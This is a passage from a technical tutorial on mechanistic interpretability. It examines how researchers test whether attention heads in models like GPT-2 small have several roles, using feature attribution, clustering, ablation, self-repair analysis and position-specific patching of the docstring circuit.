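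That search could find only succession, because it put in only items from sequences. To see what else head 12.0 does, Gould and colleagues sampled 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of training text. They mean-ablated the head's direct effect at every position and kept the positions where this made the prediction worse. They then sorted these with four rules:

- **Successorship:** the correct next token is the successor of one of the five tokens that get the most attention.
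- **Acronym:** the correct next token is an acronym, and its last letter is the first letter of the most attended token. For example, the head helps to predict "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (".
- **Copying:** the correct next token has already occurred and is among the five most attended.
- **Greater-than:** the correct next token comes later in a sequence than one of the five most attended, but isn't its successor.

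Successorship accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss (the model's prediction error). The other three behaviours together made up about a third, and the remaining 28.7% fit no rule. Acronyms are therefore part of what the head does in ordinary text, without prompts written to elicit them. Gould and colleagues called the combination of successorship and acronyms the cleanest example of polysemanticity in a language model up to then.

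The rules refer to the correct next token, so they can't describe a role that lowers the score of wrong answers. They also exclude every position where the head makes the prediction worse. Successorship and acronyms can both fit the same position, since the text after "the First Limited Corporation" could continue with "Second" or with "FLC".

### Attributing learned features to a head

Hand-written rules find only what the analyst thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, can suggest roles that nobody listed. Kissane and colleagues trained one for each layer of GPT-2 small, on the outputs of all 12 heads placed end to end, before $W_O$. Each learned direction $d_i$, or feature, therefore consists of 12 slices, one per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

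$$s_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If a feature is spread evenly over the layer, each head has a share of 0.083. For each of the 144 heads, the researchers took the ten features with the highest share. An annotator then read the texts that activate them and judged whether they belonged together.

| Result | Heads |
|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 |
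| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| More mixed | 118 |

The estimate that at least 90% of heads are polysemantic comes from counting every head outside the first row, or 130 of 144. Treating the eight heads with minor exceptions as monosemantic lowers it to 85%.

Kissane and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, because a head whose top ten features agree may still have another role further down the list. If a second role made up a tenth of a head's features, ten random ones would miss it 35% of the time. The top ten aren't a random draw, so this is only a rough guide. But the figure could also be too high. If one feature in ten looked unrelated to the rest only because the SAE learned it badly or the annotator missed the connection, a head with a single role would pass as having one role only 35% of the time. Such mistakes are plausible,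 since the researchers could interpret about 80% of the features they sampled across the model, and only 60% in layer 8. I would therefore take "90%" to mean most heads, by one annotator's standard.

The survey also lets us compare the labels from the IOI circuit with what the same heads do elsewhere.

| Head | Label from IOI | Main theme of its top features |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | Duplicate tokens |
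| 4.11 | Previous token | Previous tokens |
| 6.9 | Induction | Induction |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | Phrases of reasoning, such as "just because" and "for which" |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Copying, usually names, with some induction |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | Physical and spatial properties |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | Official titles |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | Completions of capital letters |

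The early heads match their labels, and so does 9.9. The other late heads don't, which suggests that their work on IOI is a small part of what they do. But some of this mismatch may come from the SAEs. When Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's output with its SAE reconstruction on IOI prompts, the logit difference stayed roughly normal for layers 1 to 6 but fell notably for layers 7 and 8. The later SAEs may lack features for rare things such as particular names.

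Because features can be misleading, the researchers tested the role of head 10.2 without them. Its top features had suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. The researchers made synthetic prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks. This is good evidence that the head takes part in both, but a few unrelated tasks as controls would make it stronger, since ablating a head that supplies a constant needed by later layers could raise the loss on almost any prompt.

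### Clustering queries, keys and outputs

Two behaviours that look different to a reader may look the same to the head, because different tokens can produce similar queries or keys. Luger and colleagues check for this with HeadVis. To see whether the three behaviours of the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 (on years, long words and newlines) also differ inside the head, they did the following:

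1. Collect the pairs of positions $(i, j)$ where the head moves the most, measured by the length of $o_{ij} = A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$.
2. Record the query $q_i$, the key $k_j$ and the output $o_{ij}$ for each pair.
3. Run principal component analysis (PCA) on each of the three sets. PCA finds the few directions along which the vectors vary most.
4. Colour the points by simple token rules, and see whether the colours form separate clusters. The rule for years, for instance, is that the key is "1" and the query is a three-digit number right after it.

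All three sets split into clean clusters, one per behaviour. The three behaviours also covered most of the examples the researchers browsed, so the researchers were fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

They nevertheless treat PCA as a way to find hypotheses, and warn that it can mislead in two ways. First, the directions with the most variance may have no effect on attention. For example, suppose a query is $q_i = q'_i + c_i$, where $c_i \cdot k_j$ is the same for every key $j$. Then $c_i$ adds the same amount to every attention score in the row, and the softmax cancels it, even if $c_i$ moves the points far apart in the plot. Second, two roles may differ only along directions with little variance, which the plot leaves out. Roles that write short vectors may also be missing from the sample, because pairs are selected by output length.

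Clusters can also reflect differences in content. A head that copies whatever it attends to writes one kind of vector for digits and another for names, so its outputs may form two clusters even though it follows one rule. As a baseline, analysts should therefore check how far apart the clusters are for a head they already believe only copies.

A clear cluster can still be described wrongly. Judging from individual examples, the year behaviour seemed to cover 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

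### Labelling directions in the weights

A method from September 2026 looks for several roles in every head automatically. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, split a head's matching rule into parts with the singular value decomposition:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_r \lambda_r\, a_r b_r^\top, \qquad q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_r \lambda_r (a_r \cdot x_i)(b_r \cdot x_j)$$

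Each term pairs a direction at the attending position with a direction at the attended position. A language model labeled the three largest directions of each kind for every head of Llama 3.2-1B. In head 11.25, one pair matches words for festivals with months and seasonal events, so that "pumpkin" attends to "Halloween". Another pair involves phrases like "from" plus a place and abbreviations such as "NY". Setting $\lambda_r$ to zero for the festival pair weakened the attention from "pumpkin".

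The ablation is better evidence than the labels. Cho and colleagues point out that automatic labelling gives plausible explanations even for random directions, so a high score doesn't show that a direction is meaningful. The decomposition also forces the directions to be perpendicular, so if two roles use overlapping directions, the singular vectors can't match both exactly, and one label may describe a mixture of the two.

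### One role or several?

All these tests can mistake a single role for several if the analyst describes it too narrowly. The top features of head 8.1 in GPT-2 small each copy a preposition, such as "with", "for" or "from". These count as one role because "copies prepositions" covers them all. Head 5.10 is harder to classify. All ten of its features promote words that suit the current context, but some of the contexts are unrelated. The annotator called it polysemantic, though Kissane and colleagues say it could also be a general "context" head.

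The same doubt applies to translation models. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports several heads that serve more than one relation between words, with examples in EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 across different languages and grammatical phenomena. It suggests that each head's outputs share some component that helps with all the relations it serves. If so, these heads may have one broad role. The paper leaves this question for future work.

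A description like "attends to useful tokens" is so broad that it fits every head and predicts nothing. A broad description is worth adopting only if it correctly predicts cases that the narrow ones don't cover. For example, the line-width head's behaviours on years and on long words could both be instances of "attend to the earlier piece of a string that the tokenizer split". That rule predicts that 1990 should work as well as 1776, but it doesn't. This is evidence against merging the two behaviours, at least under a rule this simple.

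Researchers can test competing descriptions of a head on inputs where those descriptions predict different behavior. Kissane and colleagues did this for heads 5.1 and 5.5, which both perform induction. Features suggested that 5.1 needs a match of at least two preceding tokens, while 5.5 needs only one. They took real passages with a long match and replaced one token so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43. The result makes the description of 5.1 more precise but does not show that it has a second role.

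The weights offer evidence of another kind. Take two features with directions $f$ and $g$ that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, and compare them after the head's key matrix has acted on them:

$$\cos(W_K f,\; W_K g)$$

If comparing two features gives a high result, the head attends to them in nearly the same way, which favours one role. Luger and colleagues found this for the answer-selection head, and it is the main reason they lean towards a single role there. For the year behaviour of the line-width head, the closest features were all about years. Feature comparisons like these can reveal relations that a PCA plot of a few directions misses.

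The weights also provide evidence about whether the successor head has more than one role. Gould and colleagues found that its map from input to output favours later items in a sequence over earlier ones, even when the direct successor is excluded. Given "first", it raises the logit for "third" more than it would raise the logit for an earlier item given a later one. So "greater-than" may be a side effect of succession, and I would count the two as one role. The case for treating acronyms as a separate role is stronger, because this kind of ordering doesn't turn "Microsoft Test Manager" into "MT".

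Selective ablation can also help. If removing one direction from a head stops behaviour A but not B, and removing another stops B but not A, then the two behaviours use different parts of the head. Both ablations are needed, since B might survive the first only because it is easier. For head 11.25, an analyst would check that place matching survives without the festival pair, and that the festival pair survives without place matching. Even a clean result doesn't prove that the roles are unrelated, because separate parts count as separate roles only if no shared rule predicts what both of them do. An analyst could probably remove "with" from the preposition copier and leave "from" intact, although the same rule predicts both.

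Luger and colleagues propose testing this more directly by replacing the head with several new heads that together reproduce its original output. Each new head has its own weights and one behaviour.

$$h(x)_i \approx \sum_r h_r(x)_i$$

As of May 2026 they listed this as an open problem. One difficulty in replacing a head with a separate head for each role is the softmax. When two roles are active at the same position, they share a total attention of one in the original head, but each new head has a total of one to itself. The new heads would have to put the extra attention somewhere, such as on an attention sink, and reproduce the original split without access to each other's matches. A successful replacement would also need the check for a shared rule, because a head whose single role is copying prepositions could be split into one head per preposition.

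### Roles that several heads share

Tests on single heads miss roles that heads perform only as a group. The feature survey is especially likely to miss them because it ranks features by how much they depend on one head. Kissane and colleagues found a feature in another small model that is active in questions beginning with "Which". Three heads each explained more than 10% of its variance, so the feature could easily be missing from all three heads' top-ten lists.

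*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weight matrices into learned pieces without assuming that each piece belongs to a head. Most of the query and key pieces had some weight in every head, and none was confined to a single head. As the paper says, this is weak evidence that the computations are distributed across heads, because a small weight in a head may have no effect.

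Researchers can properly test whether a head has more than one role when they know what the model ought to compute. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* trained transformers on sequences produced by several independent hidden processes, all of which the model had to track. Some heads specialised in one process, some worked together on one, and some contributed to several. The task determines only the sum of the heads' contributions, so training can divide the work among them in many ways. A head that is hard to interpret may therefore be polysemantic, or it may be one part of a computation that is clear only in the sum. Before concluding that such a head has many roles, an analyst should add up what the layer's heads write to see whether a simpler pattern appears. The paper does this with a measure that combines where the heads attend with what they write. This measure recovers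 the expected computation even when the individual attention maps are impossible to interpret.

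## Ablating a head that has several roles

Like a patching score, the result of ablating a head combines every role that is active on the test prompts. It also includes whatever the rest of the model does in response. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, separate these two parts. They define a head's direct effect (DE) as the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Later components have then made up the other 0.3, which they call self-repair. For a head with several roles the direct effect is itself a sum, with one term for each role $r$:

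$$\Delta \text{logit} = \sum_r \Delta \text{DE}_r + \text{response of later components}$$

Ablating a head measures only the total effect of losing all its roles. If that total is near zero, two roles may have cancelled out, or later components may have compensated for the loss. A role that works only through later heads, such as S-inhibition, has almost no direct effect on the output, so its loss appears in the indirect effect.

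### What each kind of ablation removes

The usual kinds of ablation differ in which roles they remove:

- **Zero ablation** removes every role, along with any constant part of the output.
- **Mean ablation** spares any role that writes the same vector on all the reference prompts.
- **Resample ablation** removes whatever differs between the test prompt and the donor prompt. It also inserts what the head wrote on the donor prompt, which may come from another role.
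- **Redirected attention** changes where the head reads from but leaves its values and output matrix alone. It removes roles that depend on the attention it overrides.

With mean ablation, the choice of reference prompts determines which of a head's roles are removed. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would have kept the signal that a name repeats. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names. They also averaged separately within each template to preserve information about grammar, so if one of their heads tracked grammar, the ablation would have left much of that role in place.

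An experimenter can redirect a head's attention by blocking a single token, or by sending all the attention to the first token, as in the tests of head 1.4. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) instead gives every token up to position $i$ the same weight, $1/(i+1)$ when counting from zero. This removes any preference for particular tokens, but it would hardly change a role that already averages over the whole text.

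Ablation can also do damage unrelated to the loss of a role. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later components. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, which they find by gradient descent. For the median component on IOI, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling, so most of the damage measured by those standard methods came from spoofing.

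Zero ablation does worst in this comparison, and other results are consistent with that. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits need more components to perform well when everything outside them is zero-ablated. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M could raise the correct logit even where the head had been helping. Only the final normalisation could have caused this, because nothing else came after the head.

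### A case in which the methods disagree

The invented head 7.5 from the IOI example shows how much the results can differ. Its name role adds 2.0 to the logit difference between Mary and John, and its opener role subtracts 1.8. Suppose that it also writes a constant vector on every prompt, which a later component uses to add another 1.0. Real heads can write such a constant through a value bias. Because the attention weights sum to one, the bias reaches the output unchanged wherever the head attends.

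The head gives half its attention to Mary and half to the second John. If nothing else in the model responds, the interventions have these effects:

| Intervention at the final position | Name role | Opener role | Constant | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.0 | −1.8 | +1.0 | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Mean over prompts with three random names | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
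| Resample from a prompt with Alice in place of Mary | 0 | −1.8 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Resample from a prompt in which Mary is the giver | −2.0 | +1.8 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Block attention to Mary | 0 | −3.6 | +1.0 | −3.8 |

Blocking attention to Mary has the largest effect because the softmax moves the freed attention to the second John, which doubles the opener role. Setting Mary's weight to zero after the softmax instead leaves the opener role at −1.8. But the remaining weights then sum to a half, which halves the constant, and the change is −2.5.

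Only the resample with Alice isolates the name role. To choose that donor prompt, the analyst must already know about the opener role, so they should test for several roles before ablating the head.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such replacements on a common scale. Take a single activation that equals $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. Replacing it with $v$ gives a dose

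$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the other prompt's value. If $a = 3$ and $a' = 1$, zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which goes beyond a swap. On the partner prompt, where $a = 1$ and $a' = 3$, it gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the experimenter wanted to remove. A head with two roles usually writes along more than one direction, so a single ablation can give each role a different dose.

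### The same heads in two tasks

A head that matters in two tasks may have the same role in both or a different role in each. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI with a task called Colored Objects. Each Colored Objects prompt starts with a solved example, then lists, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. The paper uses GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on this task.

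The researchers ran path patching on both tasks, working backwards from the logits, and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. In both circuits, duplicate token and induction heads find the repeated word, and mostly the same mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ in how they guide the mover heads. On IOI, three inhibition heads make the mover heads attend less to the repeated name, and a negative mover head lowers that name's score. On Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads pass along which object the question asks about.

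GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) and the negative mover (19.1) to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only 19.1 gave 78.1%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts.

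This is good evidence that the inhibition heads' output affects the movers in the same way in both tasks. But a role also includes where a head attends, and the experimenters used the right answers to set the attention. Without the intervention, the heads attended to a repeated name on IOI, while on Colored Objects they attended to colour words that hadn't been repeated. The intervention can't show whether the same rule determines where the heads attend in both tasks.

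The case for a single general role is stronger for the mover heads. In both tasks, the more they attend to a word, the more they raise its logit. The same role might also explain a third task, in which some of these heads attend to "France" in "The capital of France is" but promote "Paris". The output here depends heavily on what early MLPs have added to the vector at "France". If they have already added information about Paris, a head that copies whatever information the vector contains could promote "Paris" without having a second role. An analyst could test this by applying the head's $W_O W_V$ to that vector with and without the MLPs' contribution.

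The measured overlap between two circuits also depends on the denominator. The 78% is the share of all heads in either circuit that appear in both. For the Greater-Than task, Merullo and colleagues divided by only the 18 components of the Greater-Than circuit, including MLPs, and found a 17% overlap with IOI.

Overlap also shrank in larger models. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on IOI were also in the top ten for Colored Objects, but in GPT-2 XL none were. Yet five of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL acted as movers or negative movers on Colored Objects. A head can therefore keep its role in a second task without being among the most important heads there, and comparing circuits would miss this.

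### How backup heads hide a role

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, re-examined the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The effect of removing both groups together was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

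Each group therefore hides the other's role. An analyst who ablated only head 10.2, first on IOI and then on digit copying, could easily conclude that the head copies digits and has little to do with names.

To find such heads, Gong and colleagues measure how much a candidate's importance grows once the main heads are gone:

1. Ablate the candidate alone and record the size of the change in the model's output.
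2. Ablate the main heads. Then ablate the candidate as well, and record the size of the further change.
3. Subtract the first size from the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

This ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ablating each head in the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method detects backups for the particular heads removed. It is less reliable elsewhere. The scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests on four types of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

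A head with two roles can even appear to change sign, because later components may compensate for one role only. Suppose that when head 7.5 stops writing, a backup head restores 1.5 of the 2.0 that the name role supplied, and nothing replaces the opener role. Mean ablation then changes the logit difference by

$$-2.0 + 1.8 + 1.5 = +1.3$$

The analyst would conclude that 7.5 works against the right answer, although its net contribution in the intact model is positive.

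Researchers still disagree about why compensation happens. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as a cause, since this training method randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. Rushing and Nanda found compensation for the loss of single heads in many models on ordinary text. It was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and they doubted that it had a single mechanism. Changes in the final normalisation explained up to about 30% of it on average. Some of the rest came from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is ablated.

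Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is a single explanation. In their account, a later component's contribution to the answer is a straight line in the dose given to an earlier one:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

When $\gamma$ is negative, the contribution rises as the earlier signal weakens. The same relationship holds in the intact model, so the component doesn't need to detect a failure. For example, with invented values of $\text{own} = 1.7$ and $\gamma = -1.1$, a head would contribute 0.6 in the intact model and 1.7 once the signal is gone. On IOI, seven of the ten testable heads followed this rule, all with negative $\gamma$. This pattern fits the backup heads well.

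Most of their evidence comes from one true-or-false task, at a single token position, so it's unclear whether the same rule explains the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text. Either way, "backup" may be a misleading name for these heads. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers also move names on ordinary text while the regular name movers are intact. Copying names would then be one of the backup heads' normal roles, which the IOI prompts happen to suppress.

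Compensation interferes more with measuring how much each head matters than with deciding which heads belong in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial compensation. Heads near the cut-off are more likely to be missed, as are heads tested on narrow sets of prompts where compensation is nearly complete.

### Causal Head Gating

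Because a head's importance depends on which other heads are present, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjust all heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1:

$$h(x)_i = G_h \, W_O r_i$$

A gate of 1 leaves the head alone, and a gate of 0 is zero ablation. With the model's weights frozen, they fit the gates by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

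The first term is the model's loss on the target texts $y$. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is a clipped inverse sigmoid, which grows with the gate, and $\lambda$ is a small weight unrelated to the dose above. The researchers first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From that starting point they fit them twice more, once with a positive $\lambda$ that pushes gates towards 1, giving $G^+$, and once with a negative $\lambda$ that pushes them towards 0, giving $G^-$. Each head then gets a score for each of three classes:

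| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ | Little change |

The method needs no matched prompts, so it works on tasks such as open-ended mathematics. Nam and colleagues applied it to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using ten random seeds for each model and task. Ablating heads in order of their scores changed performance in the expected directions, but few heads kept the same class from run to run.

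| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% of heads | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3–19% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% |

At most 1.3% of heads were interfering in every run. Requiring all ten runs to agree is strict, since a head with an independent 90% chance of being facilitating in each run would be facilitating in all ten only 35% of the time. The gap for syntax is still very large. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many sets of heads, each enough for the task, and that a head's contribution depends on the other heads.

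Changing category between fits doesn't show that a head is polysemantic. A head with one role and a good substitute would be facilitating when the fit switches off the substitute and irrelevant when it doesn't. But some heads were facilitating in one fit and interfering in another. In the smallest model, 72% of heads were facilitating on syntax at least once and 57% were interfering at least once, so at least 29% were both.

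A head with two roles could produce such a reversal. Keeping head 7.5 helps a little if no other head copies names. If another head already copies them, 7.5's name role adds little, and its opener role makes the head harmful overall. But a head with one role could also help or hurt depending on what other heads write, so the reversal only identifies heads worth testing further. The gates can't separate a head's roles, because each gate scales the head's whole output.

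### Working out what an ablation shows

An easy way to check a head's label is to test a second task about which the label makes a prediction. If a head is a "name mover", ablating it should hurt performance on other tasks that require copying names, but not on digit copying. An unrelated task should again serve as a control.

A second task can also reveal overlap that depends on the direction of the test. Nam and colleagues fitted gates to destroy a model's performance on one form of a task while preserving it on another. In one form the model had to infer the task from examples, and in the other it followed a written instruction. They then tested the gates on turning singular words into plurals, a task they had left out of the fitting. Gates that targeted instructions lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0% and accuracy with examples from 98% to 92%. Gates that targeted examples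 lowered accuracy with examples to 0%, but they also lowered accuracy with instructions to 21%. Either result alone would have given a misleading idea of how separate the two sets of heads are.

Measuring the loss on ordinary text can expose roles that no chosen task covers. The average loss can hide these roles because many heads matter at only a few positions. If ablating a head raises the loss by 0.5 at 2% of positions and has no effect elsewhere, the average rises by only 0.01. Rushing and Nanda therefore ranked positions by each head's direct effect and studied the top 2%. An analyst looking for more roles should read the text around those positions and around positions where ablation lowers the loss, since a role can also make predictions worse.

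Even a large and specific drop in performance doesn't show what the head does. Ablation may have removed a role, a constant that later layers need, or part of a vector whose length affects normalisation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) adds that a component's importance isn't fixed if its effect depends on which other components are present. The result of an ablation depends on the head, the prompts, the replacement value and the rest of the model.

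Narrower interventions reveal more about a head's role than ablating the whole head. Zero-ablating the content gatherer heads in GPT-2 medium lowered accuracy on Colored Objects to about chance, which shows only that the model needs them. Merullo and colleagues then blocked these heads' attention from the final position to single words. Blocking attention to the name of the object in question lowered accuracy about as much as removing the heads, while blocking attention to the word "color" did not lower it, although the heads attend strongly to both.

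## Splitting a head by token position

Patching a head's output at only one token position narrows the intervention. If the head performs two roles at different positions, this separates them. Head 1.4 of the docstring model is a clear example.

### The docstring circuit

A docstring is the description inside a Python function. In one common format, each argument has a line that starts with ":param" and the argument's name. In 2023 researchers studied how the model predicts these names. If a function's definition lists the arguments "load, size, files" and the docstring has already covered "load" and "size", then "files" should follow the third "param".

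The model could solve this in several ways, such as counting lines. To isolate one method, the researchers added more arguments to the definition, so that counting would give a wrong name. The model could still get the right name by finding the last documented name, "size", in the definition and taking the name after it. On these harder prompts, the model chose the right name 56% of the time, compared with 17% for chance.

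The researchers measured the logit of the right name minus the highest logit among the wrong names. They used noising, on one head and one position at a time. Three corruptions gave three different pictures:

1. **Replacing "files" in the definition.** Heads 3.0 and 3.6 mattered most, at the third "param". They attend to all the arguments in the definition, but about twice as much to "files", and copy what they find to the output.
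2. **Replacing "load" and "size" in the definition.** Two more heads now mattered. Head 1.4 did so at the comma after "size", where it attends to "size". Head 2.0 did so at "files", where it attends to that comma. Together they carry information about "size" to the name that follows it. The researchers called both of them fuzzy previous-token heads, because they attend to the last few tokens and not only to the one just before.
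3. **Replacing "load" and "size" in the docstring.** Head 1.4 mattered again, but this time at the third "param", where it attends to "size" in the docstring. This looks like induction, since "param" has occurred before and "size" came after it.

The last two results explain how heads 3.0 and 3.6 find the answer. The third "param" encodes that the last documented name was "size", and "files" encodes that it comes after "size". The two heads match these pieces of information.

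Patching at separate positions doesn't prove that head 1.4 has two roles. The definition also has a comma before "size", so an induction head at the second comma would attend to "size" too. To separate the two explanations, the researchers wrote short prompts with a special token, three random words and the special token again. From the last token, an induction head should attend to the first word and a previous-token head to the third. When the special token was "param", head 1.4 behaved like an induction head. When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to that comma and the few tokens before it. For most other tokens, such as "lemon", it attended only to the marker at the start of the text, which probably means it was inactive.

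### Two heads that the patching missed

For head 1.4 to find "size" from the third "param" by induction, some head in layer 0 has to record at "size" that the previous token was "param". None of the three corruptions changes "param", so they did not reveal this head. The researchers then ran a quick extra experiment, replacing the second "param", and settled on head 0.2. They were less confident about this head than about the others.

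Head 0.4 didn't show up either. The name "load" also follows a "param" in the docstring, so simple induction would give it as much attention as "size", but head 1.4 attends more to the more recent name. Swapping the two names' position embeddings barely affected this difference, while swapping head 0.4's attention at the two names reversed it. Head 0.4 gives a smaller share of its attention to the first token as the text goes on, so its output contains a rough measure of position.

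Later automatic methods left out both heads. Conmy and colleagues call them irrelevant on docstring prompts, and *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) takes its agreement with ACDC on this point as a promising sign for its own method. But ACDC's corrupted prompts changed the argument names and kept "param" and the layout, so heads 0.2 and 0.4 should write almost the same vectors on both kinds of prompt. Patching them would then have almost no effect even if the model depends on them. The swap experiment is direct evidence that head 0.4 affects where head 1.4 attends.

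To test the whole circuit, the researchers kept eight heads (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6) and resample-ablated all the others. The circuit chose the right name 42% of the time, which is 64% of the way from chance to the full model's 56%. Adding head 1.0 raised this to 48%, and also adding 0.1 and 2.3 raised it to 58%. Removing heads 0.0 and 2.2 from the full model raised the model's accuracy to 72%, so a circuit can reach 56% without working the way the model does. When Conmy and colleagues measured the eight-head circuit again, its mean logit difference was −0.62, which means that some wrong name outscored the right one on average. The full model's mean logit difference was 0.48.

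Both tests kept each head at every position. They show how much the eight heads can do together, but not whether head 1.4 is needed only at the comma and the third "param". To test that, an analyst would have to ablate head 1.4 at all other positions.

### A false path through head 1.4

With positions, the main parts of the circuit look like this:

| Head and position | Attends to | Passes its output to |
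|---|---|---|
| 0.2 at "size" in the docstring | The second "param" | 1.4 at the third "param" |
| 1.4 at the third "param" | "size" in the docstring | 3.0 and 3.6 |
| 1.4 at the comma after "size" in the definition | "size" in the definition | 2.0 |
| 2.0 at "files" in the definition | The comma before it | 3.0 and 3.6 |
| 3.0 and 3.6 at the third "param" | "files" in the definition | The prediction |

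If each head is a single node, the two rows for head 1.4 merge. The graph then has an edge from 0.2 to 1.4 and another from 1.4 to 2.0, which together look like a path from 0.2 to 2.0, but no information can flow along it. Head 0.2 acts in the docstring and head 2.0 acts in the definition, which comes earlier in the text, and this kind of transformer never sends information back to earlier tokens. The doubt about head 0.2 doesn't affect the argument, because any head that helps 1.4 only within the docstring would create the same kind of false path.

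This false path is easier to rule out than the one through the hypothetical head 7.5, where both roles were active at the same word. Here, an analyst who has recorded the positions can rule it out from the order of the tokens alone.

### Adding up scores across positions

Merging positions also affects which edges get into a circuit in the first place. EAP, which estimates the effect of patching an edge from a gradient, usually adds up an edge's scores over all positions. Three invented edges show what can go wrong:

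| Edge | Scores | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 at one position, −2.8 at another | 0.2 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| B | +0.3 at each of 12 positions | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| C | +2.0 at one position | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The plain sum ranks edge A last, although it has the largest effect at any single position, because its positive and negative scores offset each other. Haklay and colleagues call this cancellation. Taking absolute values before summing prevents it, but edge B still ranks above edge C because many small scores add up. They call this overestimation.

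They measured both problems for EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small. For cancellation, they compared a ranking of edges by the sum of absolute scores with a ranking by a sum that lets positions cancel within each prompt. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data, and the difference was 3.9%. For overestimation, they compared the sum of absolute scores with a ranking that takes the largest absolute score in each prompt. The top 1% differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% in the control. In the top 10%, the differences were smaller, at 12.1% and 12.4%, but still well above the controls of 2.3% and 2.2%.

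These figures show that the way scores are added up affects the ranking, but not which ranking is right, since Haklay and colleagues didn't compare the rankings with exact patching effects. Which ranking is right also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Cutting edge A at every position would change the output very little, so a score of 0.2 is accurate for that intervention. It misleads only an analyst who takes it to mean that the edge has no effect at any position.

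### Scoring edges between positions

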